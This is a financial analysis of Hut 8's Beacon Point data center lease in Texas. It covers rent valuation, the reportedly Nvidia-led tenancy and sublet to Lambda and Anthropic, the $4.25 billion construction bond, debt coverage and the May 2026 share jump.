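In the $9.8 billion total, a dollar due in the fifteenth year counts the same as a dollar due in the first. Investors value the later dollar less, because they could invest the earlier one and because more can go wrong before the later one arrives. *Discounting* adjusts for this by dividing each payment by (1 + d) once for each year until it is due, where d is the yearly return an investor requires. At 8%, the $797 million due at the end of year 15 is worth about $251 million when the lease begins.

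For rent that grows by 3% a year, with each year's rent paid at the end of that year, the present value of the base term is:

Present value = R × [1 − (1.03 / (1 + d))¹⁵] / (d − 0.03)

At 8%, the part in square brackets is about 0.509. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 10.18, and multiplying by $527 million gives $5.4 billion.

| Discount rate | Base term | All three options, if the tenant takes them |
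|---|---|---|
| None | $9.8 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 6.129% | $6.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 8% | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 10% | $4.7 billion | $1.8 billion |

Discounting reduces the value of the renewal options far more than that of the base term. Without discounting, the options raise the lease's value from $9.8 billion to $25.1 billion. At an 8% discount rate, they increase the lease's value by only about half, assuming the tenant is certain to stay for 30 years. Allowing for the chance that it leaves would lower the options' value further.

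The lowest rate in the table is the interest rate on the Beacon Point construction notes, which Hut 8 (2026) priced on 4 June. Lenders required this rate for a loan whose repayment depends on this building and this tenant. They also bear the construction risk, so a buyer might accept a lower return on the rent alone once the building is finished. Hut 8's shareholders take more risk than the lenders because they receive only what is left after debt payments. A rate of 8% or 10% is therefore more suitable for them, and some investors would use a higher one.

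Tenants usually pay rent monthly, which would raise the present values by 3% to 5% compared with year-end payments. But the table measures value at the start of the lease, and the first hall wasn't due until more than a year after the May announcement. If the lease starts a year and a half after that announcement, the $5.4 billion figure falls to about $4.8 billion in May 2026 terms. At an 8% discount rate, opening the halls in stages would lower the value by about another 2% for every three months of average delay.

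Even discounted at 10%, the base-term rent is worth more than the $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion that the building is likely to cost. Hut 8 has to spend most of the construction money before the rent begins, which reduces the surplus. If it spends the money an average of one year before then, the surplus is roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion, before tax and head-office costs. Hut 8 would still own the building, the land and the grid connection when the tenant leaves. These assets could be worth a great deal if power is still scarce in the 2040s, or fairly little if the building needs an expensive refit for newer computers.

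## What is known about the unnamed tenant

The tenant is very probably Nvidia, the chipmaker whose reference design Beacon Point follows. On 28 July 2026 the Financial Times named Nvidia as the company behind both leases, citing five unnamed people familiar with the deal, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same about a month later. In its announcements, Hut 8 describes the tenant only by its credit rating.

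### What Hut 8 and the lawyers have disclosed

Hut 8 called the tenant a "high-investment-grade company" in May and declined to name it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 Jumps Most Since 2021 on Texas AI Data Center Lease* (2026). The phrase has no standard definition, so investors had to rely on Genoot's explanation that it meant a credit rating of AA− or better.

Hut 8 said in its June report to the SEC that the tenant is "rated AA- or higher". This is the best evidence about the tenant that the company has released, because Hut 8 was about to sell $4.25 billion of notes and buyers could have sued if it had misled them about the tenant's rating.

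Hut 8 didn't specify which agency's rating it meant, and agencies sometimes differ by a step or two. Based on 2025 ratings, the large American technology companies that met the threshold were Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Some of those ratings may have changed by June 2026. Oracle, which also leases data centers on this scale, was rated well below the threshold.

Two law firms described the tenant more narrowly. Milbank (2026), which advised Hut 8 on the notes, called it a "hyperscale tenant", and Clifford Chance described an investment-grade "hyperscaler" leasing the space directly. A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Taken literally, the word suggests that the tenant is not Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to such companies.

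The descriptions of the tenant are too loose to rule out Nvidia. Milbank's notice describes the same notes as both "investment-grade" and "high yield", although "high yield" normally means below investment grade. Clifford Chance doesn't list Beacon Point among the deals it worked on, so it may have relied on public descriptions. The June report to the SEC refers to the tenant only as a "company".

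The building will use Nvidia's DSX architecture, which suggests that its computers will use Nvidia chips, but all the large cloud companies buy those, so the design doesn't identify the tenant either. Hut 8's disclosures and the lawyers' notices therefore leave about half a dozen candidates.

### The reports that name Nvidia

Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report that Nvidia is behind the lease (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*). Hut 8 didn't respond to Rajan and Mukherjee. An Nvidia spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, and instead spoke about working with partners to deploy the DSX architecture.

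Nvidia had an unusually good reason to deny this report if it was false, although companies often decline to comment on leases. *从卖芯片到租机房，英伟达500亿数据中心租约曝光*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 5% the day before as investors worried about how many AI projects it was financing. A false story about up to $50 billion of rent would have made those worries worse.

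The later account came with news that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to buy $35 billion of computing from Lambda, a cloud company backed by Nvidia. A source told Reuters that the computers would be at Hut 8's site in Nueces County, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia holds the lease and that Lambda will install its chips in Nvidia's space, according to a Chinese summary by 赵, *Anthropic 350亿美元云大单背后，真正的房东是英伟达*.

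The Journal may have taken Nvidia's name from the earlier report. But people involved in the Lambda deal would know whose space Lambda was moving into, so the Journal's account probably adds some independent support.

Hut 8 still referred to "our existing high-investment-grade tenant" in its second-quarter results, a week after the Financial Times report.

Public records may not identify the tenant soon. Hut 8's project company owns the first building, so construction permits do not have to name the tenant. Texas counties tax business equipment, so the tax rolls should eventually show who owns the computers. But if Lambda owns them, the rolls could list Lambda and omit Nvidia.

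### From Nvidia to Lambda to Anthropic

If the reports are right, Nvidia is renting space that it will mostly sublet. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia could sublet to its "neocloud" partners, newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. In Lambda's case, Anthropic would pay Lambda for computing, Lambda would presumably pay Nvidia for the space, and Nvidia would pay Hut 8 rent.

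According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026), the Anthropic deal covers about 350 MW, which is the size of one of the two buildings. That building may well be the second, because 赵 wrote that Nvidia had signed with Hut 8 a few weeks earlier, which fits the July lease better than the May lease. If so, the final user of the first building is still unreported.

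A source told AFP that Anthropic's contract lasts six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Nvidia's lease lasts at least 15 years. Under the rent schedule calculated earlier, rent on one building totals about $3.4 billion over the first six years. Nvidia would owe the remaining $6.4 billion or so after Anthropic's contract ends, whether or not anyone replaced Anthropic.

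This arrangement is good for Hut 8 because a tenant that sublets normally stays liable for the rent. If Lambda failed or Anthropic stopped paying, Hut 8 could still seek the rent from Nvidia, unless the lease let Nvidia assign its obligations to a weaker company. Lambda was seeking funding at a valuation of about $12 billion or more, so it would be a much weaker tenant than Nvidia for a lease worth $9.8 billion.

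Rent is also a small part of what the final user pays. Anthropic's $35 billion is about $5.8 billion a year, and average rent on one building is $655 million, about 11% of that. If a new customer in the seventh year paid half as much for computing, the rent, by then about $629 million, would take about 22% of the revenue. The building could still be worth keeping, although Lambda or its successor would also have to pay for electricity and new chips.

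Nvidia gains a place for its chips while grid connections are scarce. Its credit also helped Hut 8 borrow more cheaply, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 мільярдів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. Many AI companies want the computing power, but lenders would not have considered a lease with them as safe.

Critics call such deals circular, because Nvidia finances or supports companies that then buy its chips. At Beacon Point, Nvidia would be Lambda's investor, chip supplier and landlord. This mainly concerns Nvidia's shareholders, who could mistake sales that depend on Nvidia's support for ordinary demand. It matters to Hut 8 if several such deals go wrong at once and weaken Nvidia's ability to pay.

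### Why the name is secret

The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* suggests that the lease forbids Hut 8 from naming the tenant. That is the most likely explanation, since a landlord would normally want to advertise a customer like Nvidia. Hut 8 also has no general policy of hiding its tenants. In the notes to its second-quarter results, Hut 8 (2026) named Fluidstack, a cloud company, as the leaseholder at River Bend, though it withheld the name of the AI developer that signed its December lease.

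Large tenants often ask for confidentiality so that competitors can't see where they are adding capacity. Nvidia would have two further reasons. Its biggest customers are cloud companies, which may not like their supplier securing scarce power for smaller rivals. And its investors were already uneasy about its commitments to other companies' projects.

Hut 8's lenders probably knew more about the tenant than its shareholders did. Hut 8 sold the notes privately to large institutions, which are unlikely to have lent $4.25 billion against a single lease without learning who had signed it. Ordinary shareholders knew only the rating threshold until the Financial Times report, nearly three months after the first lease.

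### What an investor can judge without the name

The rating threshold is good evidence that the tenant can pay over the next few years, since companies rated AA− or higher seldom default. It is much weaker evidence about 2042, when the base term ends. Hut 8 vouched for the rating only as of June 2026, and a strong company can decline over 15 years. General Electric had S&P's top rating until 2009 and had fallen to BBB+ by 2018.

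Investors who know the tenant's name can check the rating against market prices. A *credit default swap* works like insurance on a company's debt, and it costs more when investors see more risk. On 27 July, the day before the Financial Times report, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose by as much as 0.14 percentage points, the largest rise within a day since active trading in the contract began the previous November. At its highest, the cost was about 0.82% of the amount insured, or $820,000 a year for $100 million of debt.

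If creditors would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies a yearly default risk of about 1.4%, or between 6% and 7% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this protection also expect to earn a profit. Even so, the price shows that investors didn't treat Nvidia's debt as risk-free.

The rise came before the report, so the Beacon Point leases can't have caused it. 张 links the rise to news of much larger commitments, including talks about guaranteeing up to $250 billion for OpenAI. That is almost 13 times the base-term rent on both Beacon Point buildings. A company worth nearly $5 trillion can easily afford the average rent of $1.31 billion a year, so the risk to Hut 8 comes mainly from Nvidia's other promises. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, warned that opaque financing of this kind could lead to rating downgrades.

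The tenant's identity also matters because companies with the same credit rating can face different risks. If demand for AI collapsed, Microsoft could still pay its rent from office software revenue. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, so the same collapse would reduce its income, its partners' ability to pay for their space and the rent Hut 8 could get from a replacement tenant. If Nvidia were the tenant, Hut 8 would be most likely to lose it when another was hardest to find.

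Hut 8's wording in the June report suggests that the rated company itself signed the lease, rather than a subsidiary with few assets and no rating of its own. A newspaper report that names "Nvidia" is weaker evidence on this point, because journalists often use a parent company's name for its subsidiaries.

The chance of renewal is the hardest thing to judge, and would be even if the tenant's name were known. A cloud company with its own customers in the building would find leaving disruptive. Nvidia would be deciding on behalf of partners whose contracts may be much shorter than the lease, so it may have less reason to stay. But any tenant will have replaced its computers several times by 2042 and will probably be choosing where to put the next set. A site with a working gigawatt connection would then be attractive if power is still scarce. These considerations don't support a precise probability,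 and they don't justify assuming that the tenant will take all three renewal options.

### One tenant for the whole campus

Genoot said the tenant had "returned within months" for the second building, and BTW Media called the second lease the strongest possible validation of the tenant's demand.

The second lease is good evidence that the tenant wanted more power at this site and accepted the price. It is weaker evidence that the tenant was satisfied with Hut 8 as a builder, because Hut 8 had not yet delivered any data halls. The tenant also had the first chance at the space through its right of first offer.

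BTW Media also warned that a change in this customer's finances, technical requirements or schedule would affect both buildings. By August the tenant accounted for about three quarters of Hut 8's AI leasing business, but the December lease reduced that share. The December totals below come from secwatch.observer's filing summary.

| Measure | Beacon Point | All Hut 8 AI leases | Beacon Point's share |
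|---|---|---|---|
| IT capacity, August | 704 MW | 949 MW | 74% |
| Base-term value, August | $19.6 billion | $26.6 billion | 74% |
| Base-term value, December | $19.6 billion | $35.4 billion | 55% |
| Average annual NOI, December | $1.31 billion | about $2.2 billion | about 60% |

The 55% figure may be slightly low. If the unexplained $1.6 billion in the December total comes from longer commitments at Beacon Point, the campus accounts for about 60% of base-term value.

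These shares exclude bitcoin mining and Hut 8's other businesses, but those will soon matter less. *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection* (Verma and Mohanty, 2026) reports analysts' forecasts for 2028. Based on those forecasts, a full year of rent from the first Beacon Point building would make up roughly 44% of the company's total revenue. The second building would add to this as its halls opened.

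Leasing both buildings to one tenant can also weaken Hut 8's bargaining position. If Hut 8 fell behind on the first building, the tenant could ask for concessions on the second lease in return for patience on the first. Two tenants would have given Hut 8 more protection, but it would have had to find a second company with similar credit and perhaps build to a different design.

For a company of Hut 8's size, accepting one very strong tenant was probably the better choice. Leasing part of the campus to a weaker company would have reduced Hut 8's dependence on one customer but raised the chance of unpaid rent. The remaining risk is a general fall in demand for AI computing, and a second AI tenant would have done little to protect Hut 8 from that.

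## The $4.25 billion bond that pays for construction

In June 2026, more than a year before the first data hall was due to open, institutional investors lent $4.25 billion against the rent from Beacon Point's first building. They lent it to the project company, Beacon Point DC LLC, by buying *notes*, which are bonds that investors can resell to one another. The notes pay 6.129% interest a year and mature on 30 November 2042. The project company must repay the principal (the sum borrowed) in half-yearly instalments from 30 May 2030. When the sale closed on 9 June, Hut 8 (2026) said the interest rate was 1.65 percentage points above that of comparable US Treasury bonds and that Moody's had rated the notes Baa2.

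### How the money moves

J.P. Morgan led the sale, and the money went into accounts that the project company can use only for this building and its debt. The company draws on these accounts to pay Jacobs and the equipment suppliers as work proceeds. At the end of June, Hut 8 held $6.79 billion in restricted cash, presumably nearly all from the Beacon Point bond and the similar bond for River Bend.

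Once the halls open, the tenant pays rent to the project company. In financings of this kind, rent normally covers the few remaining property costs first, then interest and principal, then any shortfall in the reserve account. Any cash left over can go to Hut 8, usually only if the project meets certain tests. Hut 8's quarterly accounts mention a reserve account at Beacon Point but don't describe the conditions for releasing cash to Hut 8.

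As security, the lenders hold first claims on substantially all of the project company's assets. They also hold a pledge over the ownership of the company, which belongs to another subsidiary, Beacon Point Holding LLC. The pledge is probably more useful because, in a default, lenders could use it to take over the whole company with its lease and contracts in place, which is easier than selling a data center piece by piece.

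Neither Hut 8 nor the tenant guarantees the notes. The tenant owes rent under the lease, but if no rent is due because a hall is unfinished, bondholders can't ask the tenant to make up the missing interest.

### Interest before there is any rent

The first interest payment, about $124 million, fell due on 30 November 2026. The next, about $130 million, is due on 30 May 2027. The first was smaller because the notes were less than six months old. Hut 8 expects to deliver the first hall in the third quarter of 2027, so rent can't fund either payment.

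Rent will cover little of the payment after that, another $130 million due on 30 November 2027. A single hall that opened on 1 July would have earned about $37 million by then. Unless other halls open soon after, the project company will need around $350 million for interest before rent can cover it.

Borrowed money also covers the interest due during construction. In its report to the SEC on 4 June, Hut 8 listed "debt service reserves" among the uses of the notes, alongside the building and its substation. Bondholders are therefore receiving some of their own money back as interest, which is normal for a project that has no income until it is finished.

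Hut 8 earns interest on the bond money it has not yet spent. Its interest income for the second quarter suggests a yield of between 3% and 4%, which would cover more than half of the cost of borrowing the unspent balance. That income will fall as Hut 8 spends the money on construction.

The arrangement also makes Hut 8's results look worse before the rent starts. In the second quarter, the company incurred $56.8 million of interest on all its debts. It added only $5.7 million of that to the recorded cost of its buildings and charged the rest against income. Beacon Point will keep adding to reported losses in this way until its tenant starts paying rent, even if construction is going well and Hut 8 already has the cash for the interest.

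### What the project costs and what Hut 8 puts in

Hut 8 did not give a total budget for the project when it announced the bond, but the size of the notes allows an estimate. After $46 million of issue costs and $350 million of early interest, about $3.85 billion remains, or perhaps $3.7 billion if the project company also sets aside half a year of later payments. The notes could therefore pay for nearly all of a building likely to cost $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion, and for all of it if costs stay near the middle of that range.

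The wording of the two bond announcements supports this. Hut 8 said the River Bend notes would finance "a portion of" the construction and repay the parent for part of what it had already spent. Neither statement appears in the Beacon Point announcements, and Hut 8 described Beacon Point as "fully funded at the project level".

Hut 8's own contribution is probably small, but the public figures aren't enough to determine the exact amount. Milbank put River Bend's borrowing at 95% of project cost, which implies a total cost of about $3.4 billion and about $170 million from Hut 8. Milbank gave no ratio for Beacon Point, but as an illustration, the same ratio there would give a total cost of about $4.5 billion and a contribution of about $220 million.

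Hut 8 also calls the financing "non-dilutive", meaning that it doesn't expect to issue new shares to pay for the project. That is a fair description of the bond, but Hut 8 had to pay for early work at the site before the bond existed. In the first quarter of 2026, while it was contracting for the site's power, it raised $120 million by selling new shares. Companies don't tie share sales of this kind to one project, so it is impossible to say how much of that money went to Beacon Point.

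### How well the rent covers the payments

Lenders measure safety with the *debt service coverage ratio*, which is the income available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period. At 1.0, the rent exactly covers the payments. At 1.25, the rent could fall by a fifth before the project company had to use its reserves.

If the project company made 26 equal half-yearly payments from May 2030 to November 2042, each would be about $240 million, or $479 million a year. First-year rent of about $527 million would cover that 1.10 times, which is thin. This check is too harsh because rent will be in its second or third year by 2030 and the real payments start lower.

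Hut 8 and its lenders seem to have set River Bend's debt payments to rise with its rent. Hut 8's accounts list the principal due each year on all of the company's debts combined: $86.4 million in 2028, $100.6 million in 2029 and $238.0 million in 2030. All of the principal due in 2028 and 2029 is for River Bend. With interest, River Bend's payments total about $286 million in 2028 and $295 million in 2029, a rise of 3%, which matches the yearly rise in its rent.

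If River Bend's payments rise by another 3% in 2030, about $116 million of that year's principal would be for River Bend and $122 million for Beacon Point. Beacon Point's share is unlikely to exceed $137 million, because River Bend's payments would have to stop growing. Equal payments would have required $222 million.

Including interest, Beacon Point's payments in 2030 would then be about $381 million. Later payments have to be larger to clear the debt by 2042. At a steady rate, they would need to rise about 4.3% a year, somewhat faster than the rent.

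| Basis of calculation | Debt payments in the year | Rent in the year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments, first-year rent | $479 million | $527 million | 1.10 |
| Equal payments, average rent | $479 million | $655 million | 1.37 |
| Estimate from the accounts, 2030 | $381 million | about $550 million | about 1.4 |
| Estimate from the accounts, 2042 | about $630 million | about $790 million | about 1.25 |

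All four rows are illustrative. Hut 8 gave investors its own projections in an exhibit to the 4 June report. As The Energy Mag noted, the company "furnished" the exhibit rather than "filed" it, which lowers its legal liability for the figures.

With coverage of 1.4 in 2030, the project could lose the rent from one of its six halls and still make its debt payments. Rent would fall to about $458 million, well above the $381 million due. If two halls were out of use, rent would fall to about $367 million, and the project company would need about $14 million from its reserves. The margin is narrower by 2042, when losing one hall would leave just enough rent and losing two would leave a shortfall of about $100 million.

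The project company owes only interest until 2030, so Hut 8's best early years may come before then. A full building would bring in about $527 million in its first year against $260 million of interest, and Hut 8 could receive the difference if the bond contract's conditions allow it. The project would also have time to recover from a delay, because principal payments don't start until more than two and a half years after the first hall should open.

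Over the life of the notes, lenders would collect $7.1 billion to $7.4 billion in interest and principal, depending on the repayment schedule. That is about three quarters of the $9.8 billion base-term rent. Because the notes themselves fund the early interest, Hut 8 would keep roughly $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion over 15 years, before tax and head-office costs and without discounting. It would also own the building free of this debt when the renewal options began, so it would keep nearly all of any renewal rent.

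### Whether the lease outlasts the debt

The notes mature on 30 November 2042. If each hall has its own 15-year term that starts on delivery, a hall must open after 30 November 2027 for its committed rent to last until the final payment. The first hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, so its committed rent would end two to five months before the notes mature. Committed rent from halls that open in 2028 would last beyond the maturity date.

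If one 15-year term covers the whole building and starts with the first hall, all of the committed rent would stop in the third quarter of 2042. The last instalment on the bond, due that November, would be between $240 million and $320 million. Depending on when in the quarter the rent stops, the project company would have collected between one month's rent ($66 million) and four months' rent (about $266 million) since the previous payment. It would have to cover any shortfall from its reserves or from cash it had kept.

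The gap disappears if the term starts when the last hall opens. This seems most likely, since it would follow Clifford Chance's advice to repay the debt within the committed term. River Bend has the same feature, with halls due to open during 2027 and notes that mature in November 2042, and two agencies still rated it investment grade. But the start of Beacon Point's term is unconfirmed, so the base term may not outlast the bond for all six halls.

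The December contract totals suggest that Hut 8 and the tenant have since lengthened the base term to 16 years. If they have, even a hall that opened in July 2027 would have committed rent beyond the bond's last payment.

### Why the notes are rated below the tenant

The tenant is rated AA− or higher. The notes are rated at least five steps lower, even though lenders are relying on the tenant's rent.

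Clifford Chance sorts recent data center bonds into three groups. In the safest, a highly rated tenant leases the campus directly, starts paying on a fixed date and takes full responsibility for the rent, so the bond's rating follows the tenant's. In the riskiest, the tenant is unrated and has little or no support from a larger company. Beacon Point and River Bend are in the middle group, where the lease is investment grade but the rating agency gives the bond a lower rating because of the project's structure. The firm's two examples of structural problems are that the building might not be finished and that a large sum might need refinancing at maturity.

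The Beacon Point notes have no large sum due at maturity, so the unfinished building is the most likely reason why their rating is not higher. Agencies also assess the data center's manager separately, according to Clifford Chance, and a weak assessment can hold the rating down. Hut 8 had not delivered an AI data hall when Moody's rated the notes. If these are the main reasons, the rating should improve once the halls are open and the tenant is paying.

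The $14 billion of notes for the Oracle campus in Michigan have the same level of rating for different reasons. KBRA rated them BBB, the equivalent of Baa2, and put construction risk first among its considerations. Oracle guarantees the leases, and rent starts on a fixed date. Clifford Chance puts that deal in the safest group, so Oracle's credit limits the rating. Beacon Point's tenant has much stronger credit, but lenders there bear more of the risk that the tenant never moves in.

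In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's explained how it rated WULF Compute, a company that owns AI data centers in New York. The agency looked at how durable and predictable the contracted income was and how well the contracts protected it. It rated WULF Compute Ba2, which is below investment grade and three steps below the Beacon Point notes. Both companies depend on long leases for AI computing, so a long lease alone doesn't earn an investment-grade rating. The comparison is loose, however, because the WULF rating covers a whole company with several buildings and tenants.

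### What the River Bend bond adds

Hut 8 had sold its first project bond six weeks earlier, for the River Bend campus in Louisiana.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 30 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Amount | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Margin over Treasuries | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Rating | BBB− (S&P and Fitch) | Baa2 (Moody's) |
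| First repayment of principal | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Debt per MW of IT capacity | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
| Debt as a multiple of first-year rent | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Who supports the rent | Fluidstack, backed by Google | The tenant alone |

Hut 8 presented the second bond as an improvement in both rating and price. The higher rating is weak evidence of improvement because, as Clifford Chance warns, different agencies rated the two bonds. It attributes the one-step gap to the agencies' methods. S&P might have given Beacon Point BBB− too.

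The price is better evidence, because investors in the same market set both margins. A margin 0.2 points lower saves about $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. Treasury yields rose between the two sales, so the interest rate fell by only 0.06 points. Clifford Chance thinks the lower margin is consistent with investors rewarding the stronger tenant, but doesn't treat it as proof, because the two sales also differed in timing and in the protections during construction.

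Another possible reason for Beacon Point's lower margin is that it borrowed less than River Bend for each dollar of first-year rent. Its estimated coverage in the first year of repayments is also a little higher, at about 1.4 compared with 1.3. Investors would accept a lower margin for that even if the two tenants were equally strong.

Hut 8 also called the notes the largest, highest-rated and lowest-margin investment-grade bond for building a data center with a "single sponsor", meaning one owner behind the project. The Michigan bond is more than three times as large, but it has two sponsors and so falls outside this category. Milbank described River Bend, which came less than two months before Beacon Point, as the first single-sponsor bond of this kind.

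The River Bend *indenture*, the contract between that project company and its bondholders, shows what can happen when a lease or its income fails:

- If the lease ends in certain ways, the project company may repay the notes early at face value. This spares it the "make-whole" price that it would otherwise owe, which compensates lenders for lost interest.
- If the lease ends through what the indenture defines as a termination default, the project company must offer to buy back all the notes at face value.
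- If coverage falls below 1.1 after rent has started, the project company may repay enough of the notes at face value to bring it back to about 1.1.
- If certain changes of ownership occur, it must offer to buy the notes back at 101% of face value.

The 1.1 test lets the borrower repay without a penalty. It doesn't protect lenders, because it doesn't require the borrower to do anything. The indenture restricts new debt, payments to Hut 8 and changes to the lease.

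Beacon Point's indenture may differ from River Bend's. In its accounts, Hut 8 describes the two sets of notes in almost identical words, including a make-whole price and a buyback offer after a change of control. Those descriptions omit the lease-termination and coverage terms even for River Bend, which has them, so the omission doesn't show that the Beacon Point notes lack them. But Glennan said that Hut 8 had structured each term of the second bond "from first principles rather than inherited from the prior offering". Similar terms are likely, though the 1.1 level could easily be different.

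### Whether the structure "eliminates refinancing risk"

*Refinancing risk* is the danger that a borrower will have to replace an old loan when lenders are unwilling to lend or charge high rates. Suppose the project company had agreed to pay only interest until 2042 and then repay the whole $4.25 billion. It would need a new lender just as the tenant was deciding whether to stay. An interest rate one percentage point higher would cost the company $42.5 million more a year, and if the tenant left, it might not find a lender.

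The notes are fully amortizing, so the project company will have repaid all of the debt with the final instalment. Hut 8's claim that this "eliminates refinancing risk at the project level" is correct as long as the lease runs as planned. Genoot left out "at the project level" in his own statement, which makes his claim too broad.

If the tenant stopped paying at the end of 2034, the project company would still owe $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. That debt could fall due early if the indenture required the company to offer to buy back the notes, as River Bend's does after certain lease terminations. With no rent coming in, the offer would be worth little to noteholders unless the company found another lender or a buyer for the building. A replacement tenant at half the rent would pay about $325 million in 2035, when debt payments would be at least $470 million.

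In that case Hut 8 would probably lose the building first. Bondholders would then bear any loss that selling the building or renting it to a new tenant couldn't cover, although they could also claim against the old tenant for breaking the lease.

The builder should bear most construction cost overruns under the guaranteed maximum price. If the project company still ran short of money, for instance after a design change, Hut 8 would have to choose between adding money and risking the project. The debt is non-recourse, so Hut 8 would have no legal duty to add money, but it probably would, because it wants to fund its other campuses in the same way and would struggle to find lenders after abandoning one.

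The parent company also has refinancing risk. In May 2026, Hut 8 repaid a $200 million loan from the crypto exchange Coinbase with a new $200 million loan from FalconX, another digital-asset firm. The new loan is due on 30 April 2027, before Beacon Point's first hall is expected to open. It is secured by bitcoin that was initially worth 143% of the amount borrowed. A fall of about 9% in the price of bitcoin would reduce that to 130%, at which point FalconX could ask for more collateral. A fall of about 27% would let FalconX sell the collateral. FalconX can claim only the pledged bitcoin, so a default wouldn't directly affect Beacon Point, but it would leave Hut 8 with less money to help a project in trouble.

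### Money for the second building

The June notes pay for only the first building. The second lease has the same value. If Hut 8 borrowed as much against it, total project debt for the two campuses would rise from $7.5 billion to $11.75 billion.

Hut 8 had not sold a bond for the second building by 4 August 2026, although it had already moved the second phase into construction. Its results that day listed $7.5 billion of project financing "to date", which is exactly the sum of the two existing bonds. In November, Hut 8 (2026) said it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity". The phrase fits a bank credit line better than a new bond, because banks commit to lend, whereas a company that has sold a bond already has the money. But it could refer to either, or to funding for another campus.

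The risk that lenders would lose interest in AI projects therefore mattered much more for the second building than for the first. The first project company pays a fixed 6.129% and already has the cash in its accounts, and a rise in interest rates or a string of failures elsewhere in the industry can't change either. But those events could make a second bond more expensive or smaller. Lenders would also have to accept a second $9.8 billion lease with a tenant that many of them might already be exposed to. And if the first project company owns the whole 521-acre property, its bondholders already have a claim on land, and perhaps a substation, that the second building needs.

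After the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, unexpectedly delayed a new process for connecting large users, Chris Brendler of Rosenblatt Securities thought the risk seemed "relatively small" because Hut 8 had already raised the debt for the first building, Webull reported in August. The bond for that building does show that lenders were satisfied with its power arrangements in June. But they lent before the delay, and having the money doesn't bring electricity to the site any sooner. His reasoning also doesn't apply to the second building, for which lenders had not yet made that judgment.

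Until it has a second financing, Hut 8 has to pay for early work on that building from other sources. It had $234 million of unrestricted cash at the end of June, but the project is likely to cost over $3 billion. The lease Hut 8 signed in December adds another project to finance. According to secwatch.observer, the company plans to fund that one at the project level too, without issuing shares.

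## The jump in Hut 8's shares and Needham's higher price target

Hut 8's shareholders own what the lease earns after debt payments. On 6 May 2026 the shares rose 35%, adding about $3.2 billion to the company's market value. Brokerages then raised their price targets, and Needham lifted its target from $88 to $128. By early December the shares traded below their price on the day before the announcement.

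### 6 May by the clock

Hut 8 announced the lease at about 6:30 a.m. Eastern time, and Bloomberg had reported it by 6:35. Hut 8 released its first-quarter results at about 6:45. In trading before the Nasdaq's 9:30 opening, the shares had already been up by as much as 36% when Gill's *HUT 8’s AI Pivot Is Paying Off Faster Than Expected* (2026) appeared at 8:27. Prices from the opening onward come from Twelve Data's *Historical data*.

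| Moment | Price | Change from 5 May close |
|---|---|---|
| Close, 5 May | $80.51 | |
| Highest reported before the opening | about $109.50 | 36% |
| Opening, 6 May | $101.57 | 26% |
| Day's low | $96.39 | 20% |
| Day's high | $111.33 | 38% |
| Close, 6 May | $108.94 | 35% |
| Close, 7 May | $101.18 | 26% |

Accounts of the rise range from 30% to 37% because they use prices from different times. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* used a price from before the market opened. The news site Parameter reported 37%, which corresponds to about $110, near the day's high. Bloomberg Law reported 35% at 4:46 p.m., after trading had ended, which matches the official close.

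A reported peak of $109.88 is too low for the full day. It was either an early reading or a mix-up with the Toronto listing, where the shares had reached C$109.88 the day before. Twelve Data's table shows a change of only 7.26% for 6 May because it measures from the opening price, which excludes the overnight jump.

Gill's *HUT Stock Drops After Historic Rally* (2026) called the jump in Hut 8's shares the largest one-day gain on record, while Bloomberg Law called it the largest since 2021. Both could be right, since the current Hut 8 dates from the 2023 merger and the older Canadian company's shares were already trading in 2021.

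### The rise compared with the cash from the lease

Hut 8 had about 112.5 million shares, so a $28.43 rise in the share price increased its market value from $9.1 billion to $12.3 billion. The shares fell 7% the next day, which reduced the two-day gain to about $2.3 billion.

The lease would give shareholders about $2.8 billion over 15 years, less than the one-day rise in Hut 8's market value, even without discounting future payments. This total assumes that rent on the whole building starts at the beginning of 2028 and that debt payments follow the estimate drawn from Hut 8's accounts. Shareholders would have about $275 million a year for the first two years, while the project company pays only interest, and about $175 million a year for the other 13.

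| Value in May 2026 | Discounted at 8% | Discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Base-term cash after debt payments | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Rent from all three renewals | $2.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion |

These figures are before tax, head-office costs and whatever Hut 8 itself puts into the building.

On these assumptions, the base term accounts for less than half of the rise. The renewals would account for the rest only if investors treated the 15 optional years as nearly certain, which seems unlikely. Investors had presumably put some value on a site with a gigawatt of power before the lease, so the unexplained part of the rise is probably larger than the table suggests.

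More likely, investors were also paying for things outside this lease. Half of the campus was still available, and having a first tenant raised the chance of a second lease there. Hut 8 had also signed two AI leases in five months, which made its plans for other sites more believable. That day, Hut 8 put its development pipeline at 8,375 MW of utility capacity, although 5,315 MW was at sites it was still examining.

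### Results, momentum and the other miners

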